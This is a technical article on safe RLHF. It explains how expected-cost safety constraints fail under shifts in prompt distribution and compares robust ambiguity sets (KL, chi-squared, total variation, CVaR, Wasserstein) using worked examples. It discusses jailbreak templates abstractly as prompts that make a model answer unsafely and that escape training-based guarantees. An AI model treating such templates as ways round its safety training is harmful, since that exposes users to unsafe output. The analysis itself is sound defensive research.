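# Distributionally robust cost constraints for language models under shifted prompt distributions

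## The expected-cost constraint and its dependence on the training prompts

Developers train language model assistants to give useful answers and avoid harmful ones, but these goals can conflict. One family of methods makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers under a fixed limit, which is called an expected-cost constraint. The average covers only the training prompts, so a model that meets the limit on those prompts can still break it on the prompts that users send later. Distributionally robust cost constraints are meant to prevent this by requiring the limit to hold for a range of prompt mixes around the training one.

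A prompt distribution gives the probability of each user input. P is the prompt distribution in training and testing, and Q is the one in deployment. The policy π is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fit a language model to human preferences. The developer first fine-tunes a pre-trained model on example answers, which gives a reference policy π₀. Human annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores preferred responses higher. The developer usually assumes that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Finally, a reinforcement-learning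 algorithm trains a policy π to increase the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of π from π₀, which is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Without this penalty, the quality of the responses tends to fall even as their scores rise.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness and harmlessness instead of combining them in a single reward score. Annotators marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they ranked competing answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The paper uses the harmlessness data to train a cost model c(x, y), which scores how harmful response y is to prompt x. Higher scores mean greater harm, and zero marks the boundary between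 safe and unsafe.

Dai and colleagues began with the requirement one would naturally want, that c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy might give to any training prompt. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and put a condition on the average in its place. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write out the resulting problem with its KL penalty, here with d for the limit:

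maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))]

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The prompt x comes from P, the response y comes from π(·|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so their d has the opposite sign.) It is convenient to gather all the responses to one prompt into the prompt-level cost f(x), the average cost of the policy's responses to x. The constraint then becomes

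Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ d

where f depends on the model and P on whoever assembled the prompts.

Training algorithms usually enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that sets how heavily harm counts against reward. The policy maximises r − λc, while λ rises when the average cost is above d and falls when it is below.

Chittepu and colleagues show that when the best λ is positive, the average cost over P equals d exactly, so an optimal policy leaves no margin below the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out that without a cost constraint the ideal policy does not depend on the prompt distribution, because for each prompt it reweights π₀ in proportion to exp(r/β). With the constraint, the same formula holds with r − λc in place of r. An idealised policy that can choose its responses separately for each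 prompt therefore depends on the training mix only through λ, and a different mix would have required a different λ.

This formulation is still widely used. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes it as the standard objective for constrained fine-tuning, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds guarantees for the intermediate models produced during training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds d, but they still constrain the average cost over the training prompts. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess within any chosen tolerance. They decided against a limit on every response because optimising against the worst response would be brittle.

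### The prompt as the starting state

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this kind of training as a one-step problem in which the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is the action. The episode ends after the response because the response does not determine the next prompt. Most implementations use this one-step form, according to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which also proves that treating each token (a word or word fragment) as a separate action leads to the same KL divergence.

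The policy thus controls f(x) but does not influence P. In a conversation, it influences both, because a user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn exchanges as one limitation of their method.

### A limit that fails while the model stays the same

Suppose a response costs 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that f(x) is the probability of an unsafe response to prompt x. Of the training prompts, 95% are ordinary and the model answers them unsafely 0.1% of the time. The other 5% are risky, and there the rate is 10%. The developer has set a limit of 1%. The average is

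0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%

and the constraint holds comfortably. Now let the share of risky prompts be q. The average becomes 0.1% + q × 9.9%, which reaches 1% at q = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Beyond that share the model violates its limit, although nobody has touched its weights and it answers every prompt exactly as it did before.

| Share of risky prompts | Average unsafe rate | Unsafe responses per million prompts | Limit of 1% |
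|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.298% | 2,980 | met |
| 5% (training) | 0.595% | 5,950 | met |
| 9.1% | 1.0% | 10,000 | reached |
| 20% | 2.08% | 20,800 | exceeded |
| 50% | 5.05% | 50,500 | exceeded |

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The mix of prompts that arrive changes from P to Q, while the cost of a given policy on a given prompt stays the same. The change in expected cost is then

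Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x)

which is zero if f is the same for every prompt. A shift does damage only when it moves probability towards prompts on which the model does worse, and the damage grows with the difference in f between the prompts that gain share and those that lose it. In the example that difference is 9.9 percentage points. (The definition takes the costs as given. A cost model that misjudges unfamiliar prompts is a separate problem.)

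The model in this example can absorb some increase in the share of risky prompts because it has 0.405 points of unused allowance. A policy at the constrained optimum with a positive λ has none. If training had traded safety for helpfulness on the risky prompts until their unsafe rate reached 18.1%, the average would be exactly 1%. The constraint would still hold in training, but any rise in the risky share would violate it.

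The likelihood of such a rise depends on where P came from, and P is largely an engineering decision. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds and adjusted the prompt mix at the start of each. The mix combined prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it did not, and prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. Their final model gave harmful responses to 2.45% of an evaluation set, down from 53.08% for the model they started with. They built that set from prompts written for the 14 harm categories, held-out prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The 2.45% rate is specific to that mixture, which is probably much richer in dangerous requests than everyday traffic. The same model might well do better in ordinary use, though it might do worse if users find attacks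 that the red team did not.

A favourable shift also has a drawback. If only 2% of real prompts are risky, the model in the example has an expected cost of 0.298%, and the developer may have given up helpfulness for an unnecessary margin.

### How safe answers pay for unsafe ones

The running example uses costs of 0 and 1, so a safe answer can lower the average cost but cannot offset the cost of an unsafe one. The cost models in Safe RLHF also give negative scores, so a very safe answer can cancel out the cost of an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They illustrate it with two prompts whose answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint of zero even though half the answers are unsafe. Adding another answer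 with a cost of 5 brings the average to zero, which still satisfies the constraint even though two of the three answers are unsafe.

During training, a model's average cost can meet the limit while many of its responses remain unsafe. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three prompt sets chosen so that its average cost began above, near or below the limit, with five runs on each. Under the expected-cost constraint, about a third of the 128 samples in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps. This happens because the multiplier λ falls once the average is under the limit, so training puts little weight on correcting the remaining unsafe responses. On test prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero, yet only 76.74% of its responses scored as safe.

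Their remedy, rectified policy optimisation, replaces c with max(c, 0). Every safe response then counts as zero, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. In each batch, the algorithm trains on safe responses for reward alone and on unsafe responses for reward minus a penalty. The penalty weight never falls during training, and it grows with the average of max(c, 0) until it reaches a preset ceiling. Only a few samples per batch remained unsafe at the end of the Alpaca runs, and the share of safe test responses from the Llama model rose to 91.46%. The cost model that scored these tests also supplied the training signal, which could inflate the measured safety. But GPT-4, acting as a separate judge on mostly different prompts, rated 68.60% of the rectified version's responses safe, against 45.91% for Safe RLHF.

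Rectification would solve the problem of shifting prompts if it eliminated every unsafe response. A policy with no unsafe response to any prompt in P has none under any Q made up of the same prompts, whatever their proportions. At a safety rate of 91.46%, the policy still gives some unsafe responses, and how much they add to the average cost depends on how often the prompts that trigger them appear. In the running example, rectification does not change the average cost because max(c, 0) equals c when costs are 0 or 1, so the policy still violates the limit at a risky share of 9.1%.

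Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, that the expected cost is only one statistic of the cost distribution and can miss rare, severe harms. They compare the new policy's entire cost distribution with the reference policy's, quantile by quantile, and reward the new policy for lowering costs. Unlike a constraint on the average, this gives control over the high-cost tail. The costs still come from prompts sampled from the training mix.

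### High confidence about the wrong average

In practice, the developer does not know the true average over P and has to estimate it from a finite sample of prompts and responses. A policy can look safe on that sample by luck, especially if it was trained on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses this uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ chosen by the user, it will not return a model whose expected cost is above the limit.

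The algorithm starts by splitting the prompts in two. On one part it trains a candidate policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint: the average cost plus a multiple K of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. The multiple is

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n

where B is the size of a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t and t′ are the matching quantiles of Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin compensates for the many times training consults the same data, and it makes the candidate more likely to pass the test that follows.

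That test uses only the held-out prompts. The algorithm generates responses to them, scores the responses with the cost model, and computes an upper confidence bound on the expected cost:

upper bound = sample mean + t′ × s/√n

with s the sample standard deviation. If the bound is at or below the limit, the user gets the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can fall back on the base model or collect more data.

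In the running example, take δ = 0.1 and suppose the model gives 24 unsafe responses to 4,000 held-out prompts. The observed rate is 0.6%, the upper bound is about 0.76%, and the model passes. With 3 unsafe responses to 500 prompts, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is 1.04% and the algorithm withholds the model. The formula assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples but unreliable when there are only three unsafe responses. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that assumes only bounded costs, but it needs far more data. At an observed rate of 0.6%, certifying a limit of 1% would take roughly 72,000 held-out prompts.

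HC-RLHF's guarantee was tested in 30 repeated trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed its test, and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it, because zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence), and the method never had to refuse to return a model. In a further experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the limit was tightened in steps from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each comparison is based on a single run.

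HC-RLHF accounts for sampling error, but its bound applies only to the average cost over P, because the held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the prompt distribution is stationary between training and deployment. They note that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common and that users may reword requests to evade detection, but they leave such shifts to future work.

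More held-out data does not correct for a shift in prompts. As n grows, the upper bound in the example shrinks towards 0.595%, the true average over P, but if 20% of deployed prompts are risky, the rate in deployment is 2.08% regardless of n.

The 2026 work on Lagrangian reward augmentation has the same problem. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and fit λ on a small calibration set of prompts, and they warn that the fit may suffer if those prompts differ from the deployed ones. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times, refitting λ each time, and using one of the higher values. This guards against an unlucky calibration sample, but much less against a real change in traffic, because every resample comes from the same prompts. With 1,000 calibration prompts of which 5% are risky, about 95 resamples in 100 will contain between 3.6% and 6.4% risky prompts,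 well below the 9.1% at which the limit in the example fails.

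## The worst-case constraint with divergence balls

One repair is to impose the limit on many prompt mixes at once. The developer chooses an ambiguity set U of prompt distributions and requires the expected cost to stay at or below d for all of them:

sup over Q in U of E_Q[f(x)] ≤ d

Here E_Q[f(x)] = Σ Q(x) f(x) is the expected cost under Q, and the supremum (sup) is the highest value this cost reaches or approaches as Q ranges over U. This worst-case constraint replaces the limit on the average over P, and the rest of the training problem stays the same.

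The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with the given mean and variance, including many implausible ones. Researchers later used balls, which contain every distribution within a radius ρ of a reference distribution. For a cost constraint, the natural reference is P.

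At radius zero the ball contains only P, and the constraint is the ordinary one. At the other extreme, U contains every distribution over prompts. The worst of these puts all its probability on the prompt with the highest cost, so the constraint becomes f(x) ≤ d for every x. In the running example, with a 1% limit, the model would have to cut its unsafe rate on risky prompts from 10% to 1%. With a ball just large enough to include a 20% share of risky prompts, it would only have to cut that rate to 4.6%.

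### A conditional guarantee

If a policy satisfies the worst-case constraint and the deployment distribution Q lies in U, then the expected cost under Q is at most d. If Q lies outside U, the expected cost may exceed d.

In the running example, the largest KL ball on which the model meets its limit has a radius of about 0.0143, as calculated below. A mix with 1% risky prompts lies outside this ball, at a KL divergence of 0.025, but its expected cost of 0.2% is within the limit. A mix with 20% risky prompts also lies outside, at 0.14, and its expected cost of 2.08% exceeds the limit.

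Statistical versions of the guarantee have the same condition. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) considers ambiguity sets built from data. If such a set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case bound holds with at least that probability. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for building prediction sets meant to contain the right answer at a chosen rate after a shift. The sets achieve that rate, up to a small sampling term, if the real shift is no larger than the assumed radius. The paper also derives how far the rate can fall if the shift is larger.

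Training with a robust objective does not provide such a guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-squared balls to spans of text during fine-tuning. In tests with two 8-billion-parameter models, the method beat its non-robust counterpart on most out-of-distribution mathematics and coding tasks. However, the paper lists the lack of formal guarantees against worst-case safety failures as a limitation.

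### The KL ball

Applied to prompts instead of responses, the KL divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Finding the worst Q in a KL ball looks like a search over every possible reweighting of the prompts. A dual formula reduces it to a search over a single number η:

sup over KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] = inf over η > 0 of { η log E_P[exp(f/η)] + ηρ }

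The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches. To derive the formula, take any η > 0 and define a new distribution that favours costly prompts:

Q_η(x) = P(x) exp(f(x)/η) / E_P[exp(f/η)]

Now take the logarithm of Q_η(x)/P(x) and average it under an arbitrary Q. The average equals E_Q[f]/η − log E_P[exp(f/η)], and it also equals KL(Q ‖ P) − KL(Q ‖ Q_η). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

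E_Q[f] = η log E_P[exp(f/η)] + η KL(Q ‖ P) − η KL(Q ‖ Q_η)

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side. Inside the ball, KL(Q ‖ P) is at most ρ, so E_Q[f] is at most η log E_P[exp(f/η)] + ηρ for every η. Minimizing over η gives the tightest of these bounds.

The bound is exact when Q = Q_η and KL(Q_η ‖ P) = ρ. Such an η usually exists. Q_η is close to P when η is very large, and it concentrates on the prompts where f is largest as η falls towards zero. Over this range, KL(Q_η ‖ P) rises from 0 to log(1/p), where p is the probability of those prompts under P. For any radius above log(1/p), the worst case is the maximum of f. In the running example, this threshold is log 20, or about 3 nats. Kuhn and colleagues derive the same formula from a general duality theorem.

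The worst-case distribution therefore multiplies the probability of each prompt by a factor proportional to exp(f(x)/η). In the running example, the worst-case cost reaches the limit at η ≈ 0.154, where a risky prompt counts 1.9 times as much as an ordinary one, which raises the risky share from 5% to 9.1%. The two terms of the formula are then 0.78% and 0.22%, which add up to the limit of 1%. The weights grow exponentially with cost, so at the same η, a prompt that the model answered unsafely half the time would count about 25 times as much as an ordinary one.

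The derivation also gives a bound for distributions outside the ball, because the radius enters only in its last step. For any fixed η, every Q satisfies

E_Q[f] ≤ η log E_P[exp(f/η)] + η KL(Q ‖ P)

In the example, the bound is 0.78% + 15.4% × KL(Q ‖ P). For the mix with 20% risky prompts, it gives 2.9%, while the true value is 2.08%. A developer who learns that traffic has moved beyond the chosen radius can still bound the expected cost, but the bound is no longer d.

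Real traffic is unlikely to shift so precisely towards a model's failures, but less targeted shifts can also cause problems. Cauchois and colleagues applied exponential weights to the test data of nine regression datasets along the main direction of variation in the inputs, without regard to where the model erred. Prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time often fell short of that rate, even when the reweighting was slight.

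### Chi-squared: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

KL divergence belongs to the family of φ-divergences, which have the form E_P[φ(Q/P)] for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. The choice φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(Q ‖ P) = E_P[(Q(x)/P(x) − 1)²]

Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of f under P. The change in expected cost is E_P[(Q/P − 1)(f − μ)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by σ times the square root of the divergence. Therefore

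sup over χ²(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] ≤ μ + σ√ρ

Equality requires Q(x)/P(x) = 1 + √ρ (f(x) − μ)/σ. Q is a valid distribution only if the right-hand side is never negative, so the formula is exact when √ρ (μ − min f) ≤ σ. For larger ρ, the formula overstates the worst case, and a constraint based on it is stricter than necessary.

Costs that are close to zero on most prompts and high on a few easily satisfy this condition. In the running example, μ is 0.595%, σ is 2.16%, and the lowest-cost prompts are only 0.495 points below the mean, so the formula is exact up to ρ = 19, where Q consists entirely of risky prompts. With cost models that give negative scores, the condition can fail at a much smaller ρ. If prompt-level costs have mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the safest prompt scores −20, the formula is exact only up to ρ = 1/16.

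(Conventions differ. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared divergence, which changes the bound to μ + σ√(2ρ). A radius from one paper may therefore mean something different in another.)

Small balls defined by other smooth φ-divergences behave similarly, because any smooth φ is approximately a multiple of (s − 1)² near s = 1. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses this approximation. For a small KL ball, the worst case is approximately μ + σ√(2ρ), and this formula is exact at every radius if the costs are normally distributed.

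Safety costs are rarely normal, and here the approximation underestimates the worst case. At a KL radius of 0.0143 in the running example, it gives 0.96% when the true worst case is 1%. A developer who relied on it would wrongly believe that the limit holds for radii up to 0.0176. The error arises because a few prompts have far higher costs than the rest, which the standard deviation does not fully reflect. The exact dual takes little more work to compute, since it needs only a search over η.

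### Total variation: moving probability to the costliest prompt

The total variation distance is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all prompts. It equals the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. The worst move of size ρ takes probability away from the cheapest prompts and puts it on the costliest one, so that

sup over TV(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] = ρ · max f + (1 − ρ) · CVaR at level 1 − ρ

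CVaR at level α is the average cost over the highest-cost fraction α of prompts, measured by probability. At level 1 − ρ, it is the average cost after removing the lowest-cost fraction ρ.

In the running example, the worst-case cost reaches the limit at ρ ≈ 0.041, the difference between risky shares of 9.1% and 5%. The first term is then 0.41% and the second 0.59%. This assumes that no prompt is worse than the risky ones in P. If users can send worse prompts, the maximum is higher and the tolerable radius is smaller.

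### CVaR: a cap on how common a prompt can become

A developer can also cap the likelihood ratio and allow any Q for which Q(x)/P(x) ≤ 1/α at every prompt. No prompt may then become more than 1/α times as common as it was in training. The worst case over this set is exactly CVaR at level α:

sup over Q/P ≤ 1/α of E_Q[f] = CVaR_α(f) = inf over τ of { τ + (1/α) E_P[max(f − τ, 0)] }

The proof is short. For any threshold τ, f is at most τ + max(f − τ, 0). Averaging under Q and applying the cap gives E_Q[f] ≤ τ + (1/α) E_P[max(f − τ, 0)]. The two sides are equal when Q multiplies the probability of the costliest fraction α by 1/α and drops all other prompts, with τ set to the cost at the boundary. (If many prompts share the boundary cost, Q keeps only part of their probability.)

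In the running example the limit breaks at α = 0.55. The worst 55% of prompts consists of all the risky prompts and enough ordinary ones to make up the other 50 points:

(0.05 × 10% + 0.50 × 0.1%) / 0.55 = 1%

The corresponding cap is 1/0.55, or about 1.82, so the limit holds as long as no kind of prompt becomes more than 1.82 times as common. This is probably the easiest of the conditions to explain to someone outside the field. The limit also holds for any group of users that supplied at least 55% of the training prompts, even if nobody recorded who they were.

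Because of this identity, a developer who controls CVaR to avoid rare, severe costs also gains protection against a set of prompt shifts. Chittepu and colleagues use stochastic dominance to compare entire cost distributions, and they weight the quantiles to control spectral risk measures, a family that includes CVaR. Each spectral risk measure is an average of the cost quantiles that gives more weight to higher costs. Their constraint requires improvement over a reference policy, so it does not by itself keep CVaR below a fixed d. It also applies to the costs of individual responses, whereas f(x) is the average cost of the responses to prompt x.

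### Prompts or prompt–response pairs

That difference affects how strict the constraint is. A ball over prompts allows only P(x) to change, and the policy still generates the responses. A ball over prompt–response pairs is centered on the joint distribution P(x)π(y|x), and its worst case depends on the individual costs c(x, y).

At the same radius, the ball over pairs is at least as conservative as the prompt ball. Combining any Q in the prompt ball with the same policy gives the pair distribution Q(x)π(y|x). Its ratio to P(x)π(y|x) is Q(x)/P(x) because π cancels, so it has the same divergence from its reference as Q has from P. The expected cost is also the same. The ball over pairs therefore contains a counterpart of every distribution in the prompt ball. It also contains distributions in which unsafe responses to the same prompts are more frequent than under π.

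The running example shows how much stricter this is. When costs are 0 or 1, the pair problem reduces to comparing two Bernoulli distributions, with a 0.595% and a 1% chance of an unsafe response.

| Measure of shift | Radius at which the limit breaks, prompts only | Radius at which it breaks, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.0143 | 0.00115 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.0352 | 0.00277 |
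| Total variation | 0.0409 | 0.00405 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 1.82 | 1.68 |

The tolerable KL radius is about twelve times smaller for a ball over pairs than for one over prompts. At a radius of 0.0143, the worst case is 1% over prompts and 2.3% over pairs. Most of the variance in c comes from randomness in the model's sampling, and only about 8% comes from differences between prompts. The ball over pairs allows for deployment changing any of this variation.

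*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures (2020)* finds a similar effect in ordinary prediction problems. In a simulated regression, the worst case over pairs of inputs and labels concentrated on points with noisy labels. The worst case over inputs alone did not depend on the noise level and closely approximated the true loss.

Cauchois and colleagues deliberately use the wider ball, which protects against shifts in pairs (x, y), because in practice a change in the inputs alone is no more plausible than other changes, especially when unobserved factors are at work. This argument is weaker for a language model's responses. The labels y in their problems come from the world, and their relation to x can drift, whereas a language model generates y itself, so π(y|x) stays fixed unless the developer changes the weights or the sampling settings. The ball over prompts is therefore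 the better match for a developer who has fixed both.

Mandal and colleagues use each kind of ball in a different stage of RLHF. When fitting the reward model, they place the ball around the distribution of preference comparisons. When optimising the policy, they define the ball over prompts alone, and the current policy generates the responses. But their algorithm draws only one response per prompt and computes the weights from the scores of those responses, so a prompt can gain weight because its one response happened to score badly, as it would with a ball over pairs. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this effect but requires more computation.

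### Prompts that never occur in P

All of these balls measure how the probabilities of prompts change and take no account of what the prompts contain. This causes trouble when users send something wholly new. Suppose that a small share ε of deployed prompts follows a jailbreak template (a form of words that gets a model to ignore its safety training) invented after training, and that no such prompt has any probability under P. The rest of the traffic is unchanged:

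Q = (1 − ε)P + εN

where N is the distribution of the new prompts. The KL divergence now contains the term log(Q(x)/P(x)) with P(x) = 0, so it is infinite however small ε is. The chi-squared divergence and the largest likelihood ratio are infinite too. Q lies outside every ball of these three kinds, and the guarantee lapses even if 99.99% of the traffic is exactly as before.

The total variation distance is only ε. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast φ grows. For KL and chi-squared, it grows faster than linearly, so the divergence is infinite whenever Q includes something that P excludes. For total variation, it grows linearly, and the divergence stays finite. An earlier survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), calls it "popping" when a scenario with no probability under the reference distribution gains some in the worst case. Popping is possible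 with total variation but not with KL, because the KL dual multiplies P(x) by an exponential weight, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

Total variation thus looks like the natural choice for new attacks, but its guarantee is hard to meet because the maximum in its formula covers every prompt that anyone could send. If the model always answers some prompt unsafely, the maximum is 1, and the limit in the running example breaks at a radius of about 0.4% instead of 4.1%, so about one such prompt in 250 is enough to break it. Extra training on the known prompts helps only up to a point, because the worst case is at least ρ · max f. A policy that still always answers some prompt unsafely cannot meet a 1% limit at a radius above 1%.

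Much of the literature avoids this by using a restricted ball, which contains only distributions over prompts that P can produce. The maximum is then taken over those prompts alone, as in the 4.1% figure, so the guarantee does not cover prompts that P cannot produce.

The difficulty is greater in practice because developers know P only through a sample. If the reference distribution puts probability 1/n on each of the n sampled prompts, it gives probability zero to almost every long prompt in deployment. Liu and colleagues point out that for continuous data, a φ-divergence ball around a sample cannot contain the true distribution unless it contains all distributions. Text is discrete, but long prompts so rarely recur word for word that the effect is similar.

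A small ball around a sample can still be useful because its margin σ√ρ can compensate for sampling error, even if the ball does not contain the true distribution, provided that the set of policies under consideration is not too complex. The radius needed for this shrinks as the sample grows. Like HC-RLHF, this margin protects only against an unlucky draw from P.

Choosing total variation doesn't bring new prompts into training either. The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues takes a batch of prompts and finds the worst weights within a given total variation distance of equal weights. A larger radius puts more weight on the worst prompts in the batch but adds no new ones. The maximum in the formula is therefore taken over the batch, and it may be far below the maximum over all the prompts users can send. A policy could meet its limit under every allowed reweighting and still fail on a jailbreak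 that is missing from the training prompts.

The developer can change P by adding such prompts to the sample, for instance through red-teaming. The other option is to use an ambiguity set that allows the prompts to change as well as their probabilities. Liu and colleagues do this by smoothing the KL divergence with a second distance, so that the ball also includes distributions with new points close to the sampled ones. For language models, this requires a measure of the distance between prompts.

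## Wasserstein balls and the problem of distance between texts

The Wasserstein distance turns a distance between prompts into a distance between prompt distributions. Write D(x, x′) for the distance between two prompts, known as the ground distance. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each prompt x to each prompt x′ in order to turn P into Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

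W(Q, P) = min over plans of E[D(x, x′)]

The ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ, including some that give probability to prompts absent from P. If a share s of the traffic moves to a new jailbreak template at distance 4 from the prompts it replaces, the Wasserstein distance is at most 4s, whereas the KL divergence is infinite for any s above zero. The radius limits only the average distance moved, so the ball allows small changes to many prompts or large changes to a few.

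Kuhn and colleagues show that if every pair of different prompts is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance. Any advantage over total variation therefore has to come from the choice of D.

### The dual formula

Choose a price γ ≥ 0 per unit of distance. The highest cost attainable from prompt x, after paying for the move, is

sup over x′ of { f(x′) − γ D(x, x′) }

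Call this f_γ(x). By definition, f(x′) ≤ f_γ(x) + γ D(x, x′) for every pair of prompts. Averaging both sides over the cheapest plan gives E_Q[f] ≤ E_P[f_γ] + γ W(Q, P), and inside the ball the last term is at most γρ. This holds at every price, so the worst case is at most the lowest of these bounds. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two are equal for any positive radius, under mild conditions on f:

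sup over W(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( f(x′) − γ D(x, x′) ) ] }

We can apply the formula to the running example by adding a jailbreak, a template around a risky request that makes the model always answer unsafely. Suppose the distance is 1 between an ordinary prompt and a risky one, 4 between a risky prompt and its jailbroken version, and 5 between an ordinary prompt and a jailbroken one. Turning ordinary prompts into risky ones raises the unsafe rate by 9.9 points per unit of distance. Jailbreaking risky prompts raises it by 90/4 = 22.5 points per unit, the largest increase of any change. The model's unsafe rate is 0.405 points below its limit, so the worst case reaches the limit at ρ = 0.405/22.5 = 0.018, with 0.45% of all prompts jailbroken. In the dual, the best multiplier is 22.5 points per unit, at which no change to a prompt raises the unsafe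 rate by more than its distance penalty. The second term is then the ordinary average of 0.595%, and the first is 0.405%.

Now suppose that the model and the traffic stay the same, but the ground distance between the template and the risky prompt is 40 instead of 4. The most damaging move is then from ordinary to risky, and the limit holds up to ρ = 0.041. But the mix with 0.45% jailbroken prompts is at distance 0.18, far outside the ball.

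### Three ways to measure distance between prompts

Edit distance, embedding distance and paraphrase sets each make different changes cheap. None of them tracks harm reliably.

| Ground distance | Cheap changes | Close, but different in harm | Far apart, but alike in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Typos, swapped letters or words | "How do I make a comb?" and "How do I make a bomb?" | "How do I make a bomb?" and "Comment fabriquer une bombe ?" |
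| Embedding distance | Rewording, and often negation | "Persuade my sister to take her insulin" and "Persuade my sister not to take her insulin" | A dangerous request and the same request hidden in a long story |
| Paraphrase sets | Rewording that keeps the meaning | "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "Where can I buy coke?", if the paraphrasing tool treats them as equivalent | "How do I forge a passport?" and "How do I forge a prescription?" |

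The standard edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as a basis for robustness guarantees on text, where the usual distances between numerical vectors do not directly apply. It is easy to compute and explain. It suits misspellings and crude evasion of filters, but a translated prompt or one with a 40-word jailbreak template added is very far from the original.

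Guarantees under Levenshtein distance are also hard to extend beyond a few characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes a way to train text classifiers whose outputs provably change by only a limited amount with each edit. On a dataset of news articles, the method certified a correct answer against any single-character edit for 38.80% of the texts, and against any two edits for 13.93%. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which are much easier to certify than a language model that writes whole responses.

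An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. The ground distance can be the Euclidean distance between two vectors, or one minus their cosine similarity. Many paraphrases are close together under these distances, but sentences with opposite meanings can be close too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", whose vectors have high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple test of sensitivity to negation. Both papers propose ways to retrain or adapt embeddings to reflect negation. For safety, the developer would need an embedding that also reflects intent, quantity, and who might get hurt.

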